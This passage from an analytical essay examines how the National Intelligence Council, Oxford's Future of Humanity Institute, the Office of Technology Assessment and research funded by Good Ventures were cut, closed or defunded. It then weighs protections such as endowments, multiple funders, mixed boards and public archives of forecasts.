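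The whole office had about 2,000 employees at the start of Trump's second term. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. intelligence agency quietly cut about 200 jobs since June 1* (2026) reports that it had little more than half that number by late July 2026. Some people had wanted a smaller office for reasons unrelated to any assessment. Senator Tom Cotton, who chaired the Senate intelligence committee, had proposed capping its full-time staff at 650. John Sipher, a former CIA officer, thinks the government should dismantle the office but objected to how the administration was shrinking it.

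The Senate confirmed Jay Clayton, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, by 51 votes to 47 in July, and he took over in August. Palmer's *Secret Chaos Inside Trump's Spy Agency Exposed* (2026) relayed a New York Times report that Clayton was undoing many of his predecessors' projects and wanted to restore the office's "traditional" functions. Political Wire's *New Intelligence Chief Trying to Reverse Staff Cuts* (2026) reported that in November he was asking back some of the officers the office had returned to their agencies.

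Rebuilding the council also depends on the CIA. The Miami Herald traces a rift between the CIA and the director's office to a task force Gabbard set up to root out politicization. According to Intelligence Online's *Sur fond de tensions avec la CIA* (2026), the CIA was still reluctant to lend people to the council in late November, and Clayton was struggling to find analysts. Reports of his changes do not mention reviving *Global Trends*. A new team would need months to write an edition, and it could not replace the forecasts an undisturbed team would have published in 2025.

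### The Future of Humanity Institute

FHI's donors did not close it. Its first money came from James Martin, an author and entrepreneur who funded a school at Oxford for research on long-term problems. Sandberg writes that Martin also promoted the institute when he visited the university. The rest of its early budget came partly from ordinary academic grants, including a European Union project on human enhancement. The institute wrote less relevant papers for these grants only because it lacked private donors, but it worried that the papers would discourage such donors from giving.

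Large donations later solved this problem, but the institute still belonged to Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. According to the closing statement, the faculty froze the institute's hiring and fundraising in 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. The institute closed on April 16, 2024.

Sandberg describes a gradual suffocation by bureaucracy. One administrator invented a joke unit of work, "the Oxford", equal to reading and writing 308 emails, the number it took to get one small grant into the institute's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. But he also blames the institute, which in his view didn't put enough effort into university politics to build a stable relationship with the faculty. It made several serious mistakes because it misjudged how other parts of the university would take its messages.

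The university told the Guardian that it regularly considers the best structures for its research and had decided to close the institute after doing so. It praised the institute's contribution and expected researchers elsewhere at Oxford to continue the work, but its statement did not explain what was wrong with the institute.

Some outsiders connected the closure to a racist email that Nick Bostrom, the institute's founder, had written in 1996 and apologized for in January 2023. The email can't have caused the freeze, which began in 2020, but it might have affected the final decision. There is no public evidence that the faculty objected to a particular finding. Still, the institute closed about a year before its twentieth anniversary, when it could have started scoring its earliest twenty-year forecasts.

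One part of the institute avoided this. Its group on AI governance became a separate nonprofit in 2021, and it continued after the closure.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to study the likely effects of new technologies. Six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, sat on its board. The chairmanship alternated between the two chambers. The board appointed the director and had to approve major studies before they began and before the office released them.

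Each large study had an advisory panel of experts and people with a stake in the subject, such as companies and environmental groups. The staff wrote the report and sent drafts to outside reviewers. The panel gave advice but did not have to endorse the report, so the staff didn't need to weaken their conclusions to get everyone to agree. Reports usually set out several policies and their likely effects without recommending one.

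In 1984 the office published a paper by the physicist Ashton Carter on President Reagan's plan to shoot down nuclear missiles from space. Carter thought a perfect or nearly perfect defense was so unlikely that the public should not expect one. The Pentagon wanted the office to withdraw the paper, but the office asked outside experts to check it and then stood by it. The office survived for another eleven years, which is some evidence that its board and review process protected it.

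The protection failed in 1995. Republicans had won both chambers the previous November and wanted to cut Congress's own spending first. The office cost about $22 million a year, roughly 1% of what Congress spent on itself and its support agencies. Critics said its studies took too long and duplicated others' work, and some conservatives had long suspected it of favoring Democrats. Amo Houghton, a Republican on its board, led an effort to save it. The House narrowly voted to keep a smaller version, but the final budget included only enough money to close it.

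Congress never repealed the 1972 law that created the Office of Technology Assessment, but the office has no staff or budget. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, later took over some of this kind of work. The old office's roughly 750 reports are still online, but they rarely contain numerical probabilities, so readers can't use them to judge how well calibrated it was.

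### One large funder

Most of Coefficient Giving's money has come from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the career-advice group 80,000 Hours, estimated in late 2024 that Good Ventures supplied over half of philanthropic funding for AI safety. Its share of the field's total funding is lower because governments and AI companies also pay for safety research. The companies, however, have a stake in the results.

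The clearest evidence that funders influence research concerns which topics get studied. In 2024 Good Ventures stopped funding several areas, including research on whether AI systems could be sentient. Groups working on these subjects suddenly had to find other donors, whatever the quality of their work. This doesn't show that the foundation punished anyone for a conclusion. The main evidence of pressure on conclusions is still Cremer and Kemp's account of colleagues who feared offending funders. On the other side, the foundation has paid for studies that produced low estimates of the risk.

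Moskovitz said that supporting controversial areas took up his attention and hurt his reputation, as well as costing him money. A donor can reasonably stop funding an area. The foundation also encouraged other donors to take over the areas it was leaving, and it now advises more donors itself. It reported directing over $100 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2024. This makes the money less dependent on one couple, but if the same staff recommend the grants, a researcher they turn down may be no better off.

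Suppose each funder has a 70% chance of rejecting a skeptical project. With one funder, the project has a 30% chance of getting money. With five funders who decide independently, the chance that at least one says yes is $1-0.7^5$, or 83%. If all five follow the same adviser, the chance is still 30%.

### What could protect a unit?

| Body | Who held the power | Reason given | What was lost |
|---|---|---|---|
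| National Intelligence Council | Director of National Intelligence and the president | Partisan work, leaks, an oversized office | Senior staff, the futures group, a drafted forecast |
| Future of Humanity Institute | Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy | A review of research structures | The institute and its working group of researchers |
| Office of Technology Assessment | Congress | Cost, slowness, duplication | Staff and review process; the reports survive |
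| Groups funded by Good Ventures | The foundation's two founders | Limited attention, reputation | Support for some topics |

A statute gives weak protection if it doesn't secure money and staff. Congress closed its technology office without changing the law, and Just Security points out that nobody changed any intelligence laws before the firings of 2025. The ombudsman is also a weak safeguard because, as Curlee and Feinberg observe, that official answers to the leaders who might apply the pressure. Just Security proposes a review board outside the director's office and a rule requiring officials to disclose significant changes political appointees make to assessments. Both would make interference more visible, but Congress would have to act on what they revealed.

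An endowment protects a unit from annual budget decisions, but it is expensive. If a fund can safely spend 4% of its value each year, a group that costs $2 million a year needs $50 million, and the Office of Technology Assessment would have needed $550 million. An endowed institute also has less reason to listen to critics. And if a university controls the institute's hiring, as Oxford did, an endowment doesn't give the institute the power to replace staff who leave.

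Having several funders is a cheaper alternative with the same weakness. Suppose an institute has three funders, any one of which could keep it open. Each has an independent 5% chance of leaving each year, and those who leave aren't replaced. The chance that at least one remains after twenty years is 74%, compared with 36% for a single funder. But if the institute also has a host with a 5% chance each year of closing it, its chance of lasting twenty years falls to 26%. FHI might have gained more from leaving Oxford than from finding another donor.

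A mixed board makes it harder for one side to take over a unit's work. The technology office's board included influential members of both parties, and this protected the office for two decades. But the board didn't control the budget, so it couldn't save the office once the congressional majority wanted to take back its funding.

Public archives preserve a unit's forecasts for others to score, even after the unit closes. The law can also require officials to keep records of secret work. Warner and Himes (2026), the senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees, reminded Pulte of this duty in his first days as acting director. Secrecy can still delay scoring for decades, as it did with the validity studies that lapsed in 1962. A unit could avoid some of that delay by promptly depositing dated copies of its forecasts with an outside body, such as a university library for public forecasts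 or a congressional committee for classified ones.
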